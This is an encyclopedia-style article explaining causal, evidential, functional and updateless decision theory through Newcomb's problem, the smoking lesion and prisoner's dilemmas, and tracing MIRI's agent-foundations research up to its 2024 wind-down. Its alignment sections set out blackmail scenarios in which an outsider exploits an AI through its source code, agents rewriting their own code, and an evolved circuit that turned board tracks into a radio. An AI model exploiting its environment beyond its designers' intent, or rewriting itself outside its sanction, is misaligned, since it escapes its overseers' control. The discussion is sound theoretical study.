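# Decision theory as a formal tool for designing AI agents: the MIRI programme and its critics in philosophy

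## Causal and evidential decision theory, and the cases that divide them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and what it wants. It belongs to philosophy, economics and statistics, and most of its literature is about human choosers. From the 2000s on, researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, used it to try to specify exactly how an ideal artificial agent would choose. They found fault with two theories that philosophers had been arguing over for decades, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), and proposed updateless and functional decision theory as replacements. Most academic decision theorists who have replied reject the replacements. Both sides base much of their argument on a few strange cases in which CDT and EDT lead to opposite choices.

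### Expected utility and dominance

An agent's *credence* in a claim is its degree of belief in that claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The agent's *utility* for an outcome is a number that measures how much it wants that outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a small example. A student is wondering whether to study for an exam. She wants to pass, and she would also like to have some fun, so her utilities look like this:

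| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she doesn't. Studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1. Not studying has an expected utility of 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

A shorter argument leads to the opposite answer, that she should not study, but it ignores the fact that whether she passes depends on whether she studies. The argument is that she does better not to have studied whether she is going to pass (5 against 1) or fail (−2 against −8). One act *dominates* another when it has the better outcome in every possible state of the world, and it is hard to see why anyone would pick a dominated act. But reasoning by dominance is safe only when the states, here the columns of the table, don't depend on the act.

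But "depend" is ambiguous. A state depends on an act *probabilistically* if learning that the agent did the act would change one's credence in the state, and *causally* if the act helps to bring the state about. Passing an exam depends on studying in both ways, so EDT and CDT agree about that case. They differ over which kind of dependence should count when only one is present.

### Two ways of supposing an act

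EDT is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news. An EDT agent weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act:

EDT(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × U(A, S)

The sum runs over the possible states S. U(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and Cr(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, the credence in S and A together divided by the credence in A. The student's calculation used this formula.

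CDT is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal consequences. The formula has the same shape, with one term changed:

CDT(A) = Σ Cr(S ‖ A) × U(A, S)

The double bar stands for the agent's credence that S would hold if the act were brought about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a historical example to show how far the two kinds of supposing can diverge. If we add the supposition that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944 to everything else we know, including that Hitler never used such weapons, we will conclude that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If we instead ask what *would have* happened if Germany had built the weapons, we will conclude that he would probably have used them.

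For choices, a causal graph makes the difference easier to see. Each arrow in the graph stands for a causal influence. Say that somebody examined an agent yesterday and predicted from its state what it would do today, and that the same state now leads to the choice itself:

prediction ← the agent's state yesterday → choice

No arrow joins the choice to the prediction, but the two are correlated because they have a common cause, the agent's state yesterday. *Conditioning* on the choice means treating it as an observation. One reasons backwards along the right-hand arrow to infer the agent's state, then forwards along the left-hand arrow to infer the prediction. *Intervening* on the choice means deleting the arrow that leads into it and setting the choice by hand, while leaving yesterday's state as it was. The choice then carries no information about the prediction. If the agent starts out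 50% confident that the predictor forecast act A, and thinks the forecast is 95% accurate whichever act it chooses, conditioning on A raises that confidence to 95%, while intervening to do A leaves it at 50%.

Causal decision theorists have published several formulas for the value of an act, not all of which use graphs. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, reviews the main ones, from Robert Stalnaker's in the 1970s to James Joyce's in 1999, and argues that they all rest on judgements about what would happen if the agent chose each act. For any given act, the formulas all give the same value as long as there is a fact about which outcome each act would lead to and a few technical assumptions hold. In the versions that use interventions, the agent holds fixed everything except its choice and whatever its choice influences.

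### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought up the best-known case around 1960. Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969, in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". That essay introduced the puzzle to philosophers (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*).

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it forecast two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all of this and wants as much money as possible.

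| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both choices, and let utility be proportional to money. An EDT agent conditions on each act in turn:

EDT(one box) = p × 1,000,000

EDT(both boxes) = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − p × 1,000,000

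Evidential decision theory favors one-boxing when 2,000,000 × p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when the predictor's accuracy p is above 0.5005. At an accuracy of 95%, taking one box is strong evidence that it contains $1,000,000, so the expected payoff is $950,000, compared with $51,000 for taking both.

A CDT agent intervenes instead. Let q be its credence that the million is already in the box. Since nothing it does now can change the contents, q is the same whichever act it considers:

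CDT(one box) = q × 1,000,000

CDT(both boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 for every value of q. The accuracy p no longer appears in the comparison, so a CDT agent takes both boxes even if the predictor never errs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that an agent who takes one box when the predictor is infallible is certain to get the million, but would have got $1,000 more by taking both. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, and under CDT the dominance argument is sound here because the states don't depend causally on the act.

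EDT and CDT disagree in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin flip, though people often assume it must be nearly omniscient. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives the general condition. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, and take the average of the agent's two credences that the forecast is right, one conditional on one-boxing and the other on two-boxing. The theories disagree whenever this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 when r is 0.001.

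Readers disagreed about Newcomb's problem early on. Martin Gardner wrote about it in *Scientific American* in 1973 and gave the letters he received to Nozick, whose reply makes up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, four argued that no such predictor could exist, and five recommended some form of cheating.

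### The smoking lesion

Newcomb's problem is the case usually cited against CDT. The case usually cited against EDT is based on an idea the tobacco industry promoted in the 1950s, that smoking doesn't cause cancer and some inherited condition causes both. The idea was false, but the thought experiment stipulates that it is true. Some people are born with a brain lesion that makes them likely to smoke and also gives them cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. The question is whether someone who enjoys smoking and knows all this should smoke.

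The graph is the same as before, with the brain lesion at the top and arrows to smoking and to cancer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns a utility of 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to neither, −9 to both, and −10 to cancer without smoking. Suppose the agent's credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. For EDT, smoking is worth −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and abstaining is worth −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2. According to EDT, then, she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

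CDT uses the same credence c that she will get cancer whether or not she smokes, because smoking doesn't affect whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth 1 − 10c and abstaining is worth −10c, so she should smoke. Most people find this verdict the sensible one. Lewis complained, in *Causal decision theory*, that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Nozick called similar reasoning "perfectly wild" in a case of his own, which he retells in Gardner's column. A man may have inherited a gene that causes both a fatal disease and a scholarly temperament. He would prefer an academic career, but he takes up professional baseball because that would be evidence that he doesn't have the gene.

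It is less certain that EDT has this consequence. Suppose the lesion leads to smoking by causing a desire to smoke. Once the agent notices the desire, lighting the cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion. The two conditional probabilities become equal, and EDT permits her to smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, the "tickle" being the felt desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ellery Eells argued similarly that in Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows the beliefs and desires that produce her choice gets no extra evidence about the prediction from the choice itself, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. The standard verdicts therefore require the stipulation that the act is still evidence after the agent has taken her own state of mind into account. Writers on these cases usually assume this, often without saying so.

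An agent that follows functional decision theory one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, as an EDT agent does, and smokes in the lesion case, as a CDT agent does.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners in separate cells each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves five years. If both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the silent one serves eight. Each cares only about their own sentence. Confessing dominates, because it means five years instead of eight if the other confesses, and none instead of one if the other stays silent.

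Suppose the other prisoner is an exact copy of the agent, facing the same choice with the same information, and the agent is certain that they will decide alike. Under EDT, only two outcomes have any probability, five years each or one year each, so the agent stays silent. Under CDT, the agent's choice has no influence on the copy, which is in another cell. However likely the agent thinks the copy is to confess, confessing shortens the agent's own expected sentence by between one and three years, so the agent confesses. The copy does the same, and both serve five years.

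The theories can disagree even if the other prisoner is not an exact copy of the agent. If the agent is only 80% confident that the other prisoner will choose as it does, confessing has an EDT value of −5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = −4, and silence has −8 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = −2.4. With these prison terms, EDT favours silence whenever the confidence is above two thirds.

Lewis argued that this is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. He changed the payoffs to make the match exact. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or decline it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines. For each prisoner, the other's choice plays the role of the prediction. A Newcomb problem only requires that the million depend on something that is correlated with the agent's choice and that the agent can't affect. Nobody has to forecast anything, and the other prisoner may choose at the same time or later.

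Lewis added that the most natural way to predict what someone will do is to make a replica of them, put it in the same predicament, and watch. The replica could be flesh and blood or "a pattern of bits in a computer". Lewis would take the thousand however alike the two prisoners were, because taking it would not affect whether he got the million. Someone who declines the thousand reasons that people who decline tend to have like-minded partners, and so tend to get their millions. Lewis argued that whichever reason a person finds convincing in one puzzle should convince them in the other.

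### A decision theory as a formal object

CDT and EDT are mathematical functions as well as advice to a chooser, and MIRI's researchers were interested in them as functions. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek describes a decision situation as a credence function, a set of options and a utility function. A decision theory takes a decision situation and one of its options and returns that option's expected utility. The act to perform is the option with the highest expected utility.

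EDT and CDT are both specified fully enough to run as short programs. For each option, the program multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the result and adds up the products. It then returns the option with the largest total, using some rule to break ties. The two programs differ only in the line that looks up the probability of a state.

That line needs different inputs in the two programs, though. The EDT program can work from a table of joint probabilities for acts and states, but the CDT program also needs information about what causes what. Kocurek notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory at MIRI, handle this with causal models, which amounts to adding a causal graph to the bundle. If the student's utilities and her 90% and 20% stay the same, but conscientious people tend both to study and to pass, and studying itself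 contributes nothing, the EDT program still returns "study" because the table of probabilities hasn't changed, while the CDT program, given the new graph, returns "don't study".

The agent's designer, or some other part of the agent, has to supply the credences, utilities and list of options that CDT and EDT take as inputs. The credences cause trouble when they concern the agent's own choice. Calculating a probability conditional on an act requires dividing by the credence in that act, so the EDT formula is undefined for an act the agent is certain it won't perform. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a deliberating agent shouldn't assign any probabilities to its own acts. Joyce replied that it may, and that CDT doesn't require these probabilities.

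CDT faces a different difficulty in Death in Damascus, a case Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. Death has predicted which city a man will be in tomorrow, Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting for him there. Suppose the man thinks it somewhat more likely that Death will wait in Damascus. The CDT program then returns "Aleppo". But Death predicts well, so the man's leaning towards Aleppo is evidence that Death will be there. If the program runs again on the revised credences, it returns "Damascus", and the answer keeps switching as the credences are revised. The program gives a definite answer for any fixed set of credences, but the programmer still has to decide which credences to feed it and when the agent should stop revising them.

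## Why MIRI made decision theory part of AI alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He soon concluded that it would not, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call AI alignment, the problem of making very capable AI systems pursue goals that are good for humanity. Decision theory became part of this work because whoever builds such a system determines, on purpose or by accident, how it makes choices.

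Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in February 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Yudkowsky had talked about a "timeless decision theory" but hadn't published it. That August another contributor, Wei Dai, gave up waiting and posted an alternative, later named updateless decision theory (UDT). In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) tells the reader to "Put yourself in the place of an AI". The AI's decision algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data. It must output a string, Y. The question is what S should be, so "Run S" doesn't answer it.

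Dai then looks at what follows if S returns one output rather than another. Any program that calls S with the input X will receive that output, and so will any program that calls a subroutine that always gives the same outputs as S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, in which S may run in one place or in many. The agent should return the output that makes the whole program run in the way the agent most prefers.

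Yudkowsky answered within a week with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). He put the theory in one sentence, saying that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives a longer account. A timeless agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, reaches mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and gives the same answer as causal decision theory in Solomon's Problem, which is similar to the smoking lesion problem.

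### Defining a good decision

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, gives MIRI's most careful argument that AI safety needs decision theory. They argue that a bad choice by a superintelligent system at a critical moment could be catastrophic, and that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how the system would behave in situations its programmers never imagined. Their example is a genetic algorithm, a program that finds designs by mutation and selection, which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran in 2002 to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an oscillator on a simulated circuit board, but on real hardware it turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that programmers need to know why an algorithm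 should choose well in unforeseen situations, which they think requires an exact definition of choosing well.

The obvious definition of the best action is the one with the highest expected utility, but calculating that requires knowing what would happen if the agent took each action. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one of the actions, so to evaluate the others, one has to describe a world in which the program outputs something it doesn't in fact output. CDT and EDT can be seen as two methods for constructing these counterfactual worlds. Soares and Fallenstein argue that both methods go wrong for the kind of agent an AI is likely to be.

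### When others can read the agent's code

People rarely deal with an exact duplicate of themselves or with anyone who can predict them almost perfectly, but a program might often do so, because anyone who obtains its source code can copy, run and study it. As in Newcomb's problem, the prediction needn't be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate.

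They use two blackmail stories to show how an outsider could exploit a textbook decision theory. In Evidential Blackmail, an AI has grown rich on the stock market. There is a 0.4% chance that a company it has invested in has a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher has the AI's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends the AI a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message explains all this.

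An EDT agent that gets the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. On average, agents that pay lose far more than agents that refuse. An agent that pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million 99.6% of the time and $150 million the rest of the time, or $100.2 million on average. An agent that refuses loses $150 million 0.4% of the time and nothing otherwise, or $0.6 million on average. Soares and Fallenstein add that the tickle defence, which rescues EDT in many cases by appeal to the agent's self-knowledge, doesn't work here.

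A CDT agent refuses to pay in Evidential Blackmail because paying has no effect on the scandal. It does badly in Counterfactual Blackmail, where the researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each, unless the AI wires over $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this from the agent's source code and so releases the virus, but would not release it if the agent were one that would refuse to pay.

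Soares and Fallenstein partly agree with the many decision theorists who think it rational to defect against one's own copy. They accept that a programmer who can change one agent's code after the copying but before the game should make it defect, as CDT recommends. But they think AI designers are in the position of a programmer writing an algorithm that will later face a copy of itself, so whatever the designers write will run on both sides.

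### Why the agent would not fix itself

Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers can't rely on a capable AI to fix flaws in its own decision theory, even though it might be able to rewrite its own code. They accept, up to a point, that an agent that kept losing money to blackmailers would have good reason to change how it makes decisions. Their objection depends on when the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself.

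Suppose a CDT agent will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1. If the agent can rewrite itself *before* the copying, it will make itself a cooperator, because this causes the copy to be a cooperator too and the agent gets 2 instead of 1. If it can rewrite itself only *after* the copying, each of the two agents reasons that its own rewrite has no effect on the other, so neither rewrites itself and both defect. The agent has the same preferences and follows the same theory in both cases.

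A CDT agent would therefore rewrite itself to take account of its correlation with copies made after the rewrite, but not with earlier ones. Later writers call the result "son of CDT". This limitation would do no harm if every copy and every prediction came from the new code. But someone who has the old code can still put the agent in a problem that began before the rewrite.

Retro Blackmail is built on this gap. The researcher gets hold of the AI's original source code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. If it would do this, the researcher can tell from the original code and will leave it alone. A CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself, because the researcher's forecast comes from the old code and nothing the AI does now can affect what that code implies. If the forecast is that the AI will pay, the virus is coming anyway,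 and it will cost the AI $150 million with the rewrite and $100 million without it. If the forecast is that the AI will refuse, the rewrite gains nothing. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent certain that the researcher's simulation of it would avoid the rewrite might pay $49 million to avoid it too.

The same reasoning applies from the moment the agent first runs, so giving it an earlier opportunity to modify itself doesn't help. The story is contrived, but one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that a self-modifying agent will repair every flaw of this sort.

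The designers could instead tell the AI to work out which decision theory humans would have chosen with more time to think. Soares and Fallenstein don't rule this out, but they point out that the designers would have to trust the system to make a good decision about this before it had found the theory. Even designers content with CDT would have work to do, because CDT treats the agent's action as a single node in a causal graph. A real action comes out of many transistors, which can overheat, and some actions take more computation than others.

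### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI released the first version of the decision theory report on 16 December 2014. It was the second of six papers (MIRI, *New report*, 2014) that accompanied a research agenda, first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* and later *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The agenda covers how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to make it accept correction when its programmers have made mistakes, and how to give it good goals. It uses the term "highly reliable agent design" for work on the first problem only, so an agent could be highly reliable in this sense even if it has terrible goals.

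Soares and Fallenstein based the agenda's model of progress on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of possible moves and replies and works backwards from the results. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers use the concepts of trees and backtracking to understand why a practical chess program works. Soares and Fallenstein wanted comparable concepts for understanding general intelligence.

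Decision theory was one of four topics under highly reliable agent design. Another was realistic world-models, which concerns how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. The best-known ideal theories of learning instead place the learner outside its environment, connected to it only by a channel of observations. The topic also covers the difficulty of defining goals. A programmer who wants an AI to make diamonds may define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms, but the AI's model of the world might not be written in terms of atoms.

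*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that one has not worked out, even though they follow from what one already knows. The agenda's example is a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, which takes a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to follow. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance.

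The remaining topic, *Vingean reflection*, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge and deals with reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. An AI that designs a better successor can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor's reasoning. Results that go back to Kurt Gödel make such a reason hard to find in formal logic, because a system that proves the soundness of reasoning like its own is inconsistent.

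Decision theory is closely connected to logical uncertainty and to the question of whether an agent can trust its successors. An agent that asks what would happen if its program returned a different output is supposing something mathematically false, and it needs a theory of logical uncertainty to do so sensibly. An agent that considers rewriting itself has to choose between possible successors and judge whether to trust them.

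Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that they thought people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment in particular, and that would be risky to hand over to an AI. They admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty can sound more like general AI theory than safety research. They also conceded that causal reasoning, despite its faults, might be good enough to support a smarter-than-human system. They worried that developers could build such a system from heuristics nobody understood and would then be unable to align it.

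### Embedded agents

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who were both at MIRI, reorganised most of this material around the idea of an *embedded agent*. Such an agent is part of the world it reasons about, so other things in that world can copy, predict or modify it. Demski and Garrabrant explain the idea with two characters called Alexei and Emmy.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Demski and Garrabrant say that researchers understand agents like Alexei fairly well in theory. AIXI, an idealised agent of this kind defined by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment it could be in, gives more weight to the simpler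 ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

"Embedded Agency" describes an agent called Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold an accurate model of all of it. She can think about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

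Alexei's game is a function from button presses to results, and he chooses by looking for the input with the best result. Emmy has no such function, because she is part of her world and which action she takes is one more fact about it. Since she will take only one action, it isn't clear what it means to say that it was better than the others. A large enough world may also contain copies of her, and then it's unclear whether she should reason as though she were deciding for one body or for several.

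In this scheme, decision theory covers how Emmy can choose at all, and "embedded world-models" covers how she can think about a world bigger than she is. "Robust delegation" is about making successors she can trust, and includes Vingean reflection as well as the agenda's questions about correction and good goals. "Subsystem alignment" is the problem of stopping parts of an agent from working against the whole. It had no heading of its own in the agenda, but Demski and Garrabrant give it equal standing with the other three. They say the four overlap heavily and are all aspects of one puzzle.

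### Three reasons for the work

People who discuss MIRI's research often fail to distinguish three reasons for doing it. One is to find the right decision theory and program it into an AI. Dai's post reads like a design for such a program. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* says that getting decision problems right is "critical in building a safe artificial general intelligence". It argues that an AI whose later choices would conflict with its earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. Soares and Fallenstein are more guarded. They say their ideal procedure could never run and that finding practical algorithms is not their direct goal.

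Decision theory might also help predict what advanced AI systems will do, whoever builds them. If capable agents tend to abandon ways of choosing that cost them money, it would be useful to know which ways they end up using. Yudkowsky claimed in 2010 that evidential and causal agents, if they had the option, would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. Another prediction, from the Retro Blackmail argument, is that an agent that starts with CDT and improves itself by its own standards won't arrive at UDT.

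The reason MIRI's researchers came to stress most was their own confusion about what deciding is, which they wanted to resolve. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that they worked on decision theory because "there's a cluster of confusing issues here", including counterfactuals and coordination, which point to holes in the current understanding of good reasoning. The aim, he wrote, was never to make sure that AI systems were "decision-theoretic". He compared the problem to building a machine that reasons about probabilities without having a theory of probability. Engineers might succeed through enough trial and error, much as evolution built humans, but they would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or to find the root cause when something went wrong.

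Demski and Garrabrant also say they are not imagining a future AI that causes a disaster because it is "bad at counterfactuals". They present their work as an "intellectual puzzle", comparing it to science and most other alignment research to engineering. They expect developers who try to build powerful agents while confused about agency to be in a bad position, but acknowledge that they have not tried to argue this in detail.

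If nobody ever writes UDT into an AI, the hope of programming in the right theory will have failed, but Bensinger's reason will still hold. His reason is also the hardest to check against results, because Demski and Garrabrant mostly decline to link the problems they describe to particular failures that a solution would prevent.

### From the agenda to 2026

MIRI calls this kind of research "agent foundations", and it was the institute's main focus from 2013. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT), which MIRI announced in *New paper* as a new theory, distinct from both CDT and EDT. By then MIRI was shifting its main effort to alignment research that involved more engineering, while continuing agent foundations at a smaller scale. In December 2020 Soares reported that the newer effort had also largely failed.

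MIRI then turned to governance, a change of strategy it made in 2023 and announced in January 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the new top priority as "broad public communication and policy change". MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development. In June MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered refocusing the team or sponsoring it as a separate group, but decided against both.

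The stated reason was lack of time. MIRI praised the team's work and did not say the team was asking the wrong questions. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), found the decision odd, arguing that the benefit of a pause in AI development lies in what people do with the extra time, and that this seemed to be research worth doing. In December, MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment research but described its focus as informing policymakers and the public. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

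Demski also left MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he expected to continue working on agent foundations, mainly on a programme he calls Tiling Agents, about which features of its design an agent will preserve when it can modify itself. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, and he was raising money for 2027. His 2025 paper, *Communication & Trust*, assumes that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, whereas his previous paper treated self-modification as a special class of action with known and certain effects.

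## Functional and updateless decision theory, step by step

While CDT and EDT agents choose between acts, an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses the output of a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat an agent's way of deciding as a fixed function that takes beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns an act. The agent asks which output of this function would lead to the best outcome. It supposes that if the output were different, it would be different wherever the function is computed, whether by the agent, a copy of the agent, or a predictor's model of the agent.

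Yudkowsky and Soares explain *subjunctive dependence* with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. The calculators may have different circuits and never exchange a signal, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. The systems don't need a shared history. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would also give the same answer.

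Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris had displayed something different, a scribe copying down its display would have written something different. Mere correlation is not subjunctive dependence. The calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

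This distinction lets an FDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the smoking lesion case. An accurate predictor's model of the agent returns the same answer as the agent for the same reason that the calculators agree. A lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's choice, so its correlation with smoking is like the matching pink. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a thought experiment about contracts. A CDT agent would sign a contract to take one box if it came into force before the prediction, because signing would make the million more likely, but she would not sign a contract never to smoke, because it wouldn't improve her chances of survival.

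### The formula

All three theories can use the same recipe. For each act a, the agent builds a hypothetical picture of the world in which it does a, works out the expected utility in that picture, and then does the act with the highest figure. The theories differ in how the agent builds the picture:

EDT: E(V | act = a, observation = x)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

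V is the utility of the outcome, E is its expected value, and x is whatever the agent has observed. P is the agent's credences. G is a dependency graph, which for FDT includes logical and mathematical dependence as well as causal dependence. The "do" operator is an intervention, which sets a node's value directly and lets the change spread along the arrows leading out of it.

In the last formula, FDT(P, G, x) names a node in the agent's own model, which represents the output of the FDT procedure given credences P, graph G and observation x. The model therefore contains a reference to itself. This is harmless, because the agent can name the output without knowing its value in advance. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

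FDT departs from CDT in two ways. First, a CDT agent intervenes on its act, a physical event, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its function. The second difference, which produces FDT's strangest verdicts, is in how the agents treat observations. A CDT agent that sees x conditions on x, ruling out every possibility in which it would have seen something else. An FDT agent does not condition on x and uses it only to select the node to intervene on, which is FDT(P, G, full) after it sees a full box and FDT(P, G, empty) after it sees an empty one.

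### Newcomb's problem on two graphs

For a CDT agent, the graph of Newcomb's problem looks like this:

prediction ← agent's predisposition → act

prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff ← act

The FDT agent's graph has the same shape, with a different node at the top:

prediction ← output of the FDT function → act

prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff ← act

A CDT agent sets the act and deletes the arrow leading into it, so the prediction does not change. An FDT agent instead sets the top node, the output of its decision function, which affects both the act and the prediction. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, if the function returns "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 and the expected payoff is $990,000. If it returns "two boxes", the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the FDT agent takes one box.

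Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent who is 99% sure the box is full should still take only that box. On their account, the agent is sure of this only because it is sure that its function returns "one box". To imagine taking both boxes, it has to imagine the function returning something else, and then the box would probably be empty. The agent doesn't have to believe that any signal travels back in time. But it has to suppose something mathematically impossible, since a function can't return anything but what it returns, and philosophers dispute whether this makes sense.

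An FDT agent rejects the dominance argument for two-boxing because the argument holds the prediction fixed while comparing the two acts. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum stays the same. They argue that every way of building hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't settle which way is right.

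### Updateless decision theory

Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) eight years before the FDT paper and described it with programs instead of graphs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so it gives each candidate a probability and returns the output with the best results on average. The theory is "updateless" because the agent never revises these probabilities. It uses an observation only to identify which of its outputs is in question. If a program never runs the agent on that observation, and nothing else in the program depends on the output, the choice makes no difference there and the agent can ignore that program.

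Such an agent can still behave as if it learned from experience. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores points for accuracy. The best plan is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updated its beliefs in the ordinary way would give the same answers.

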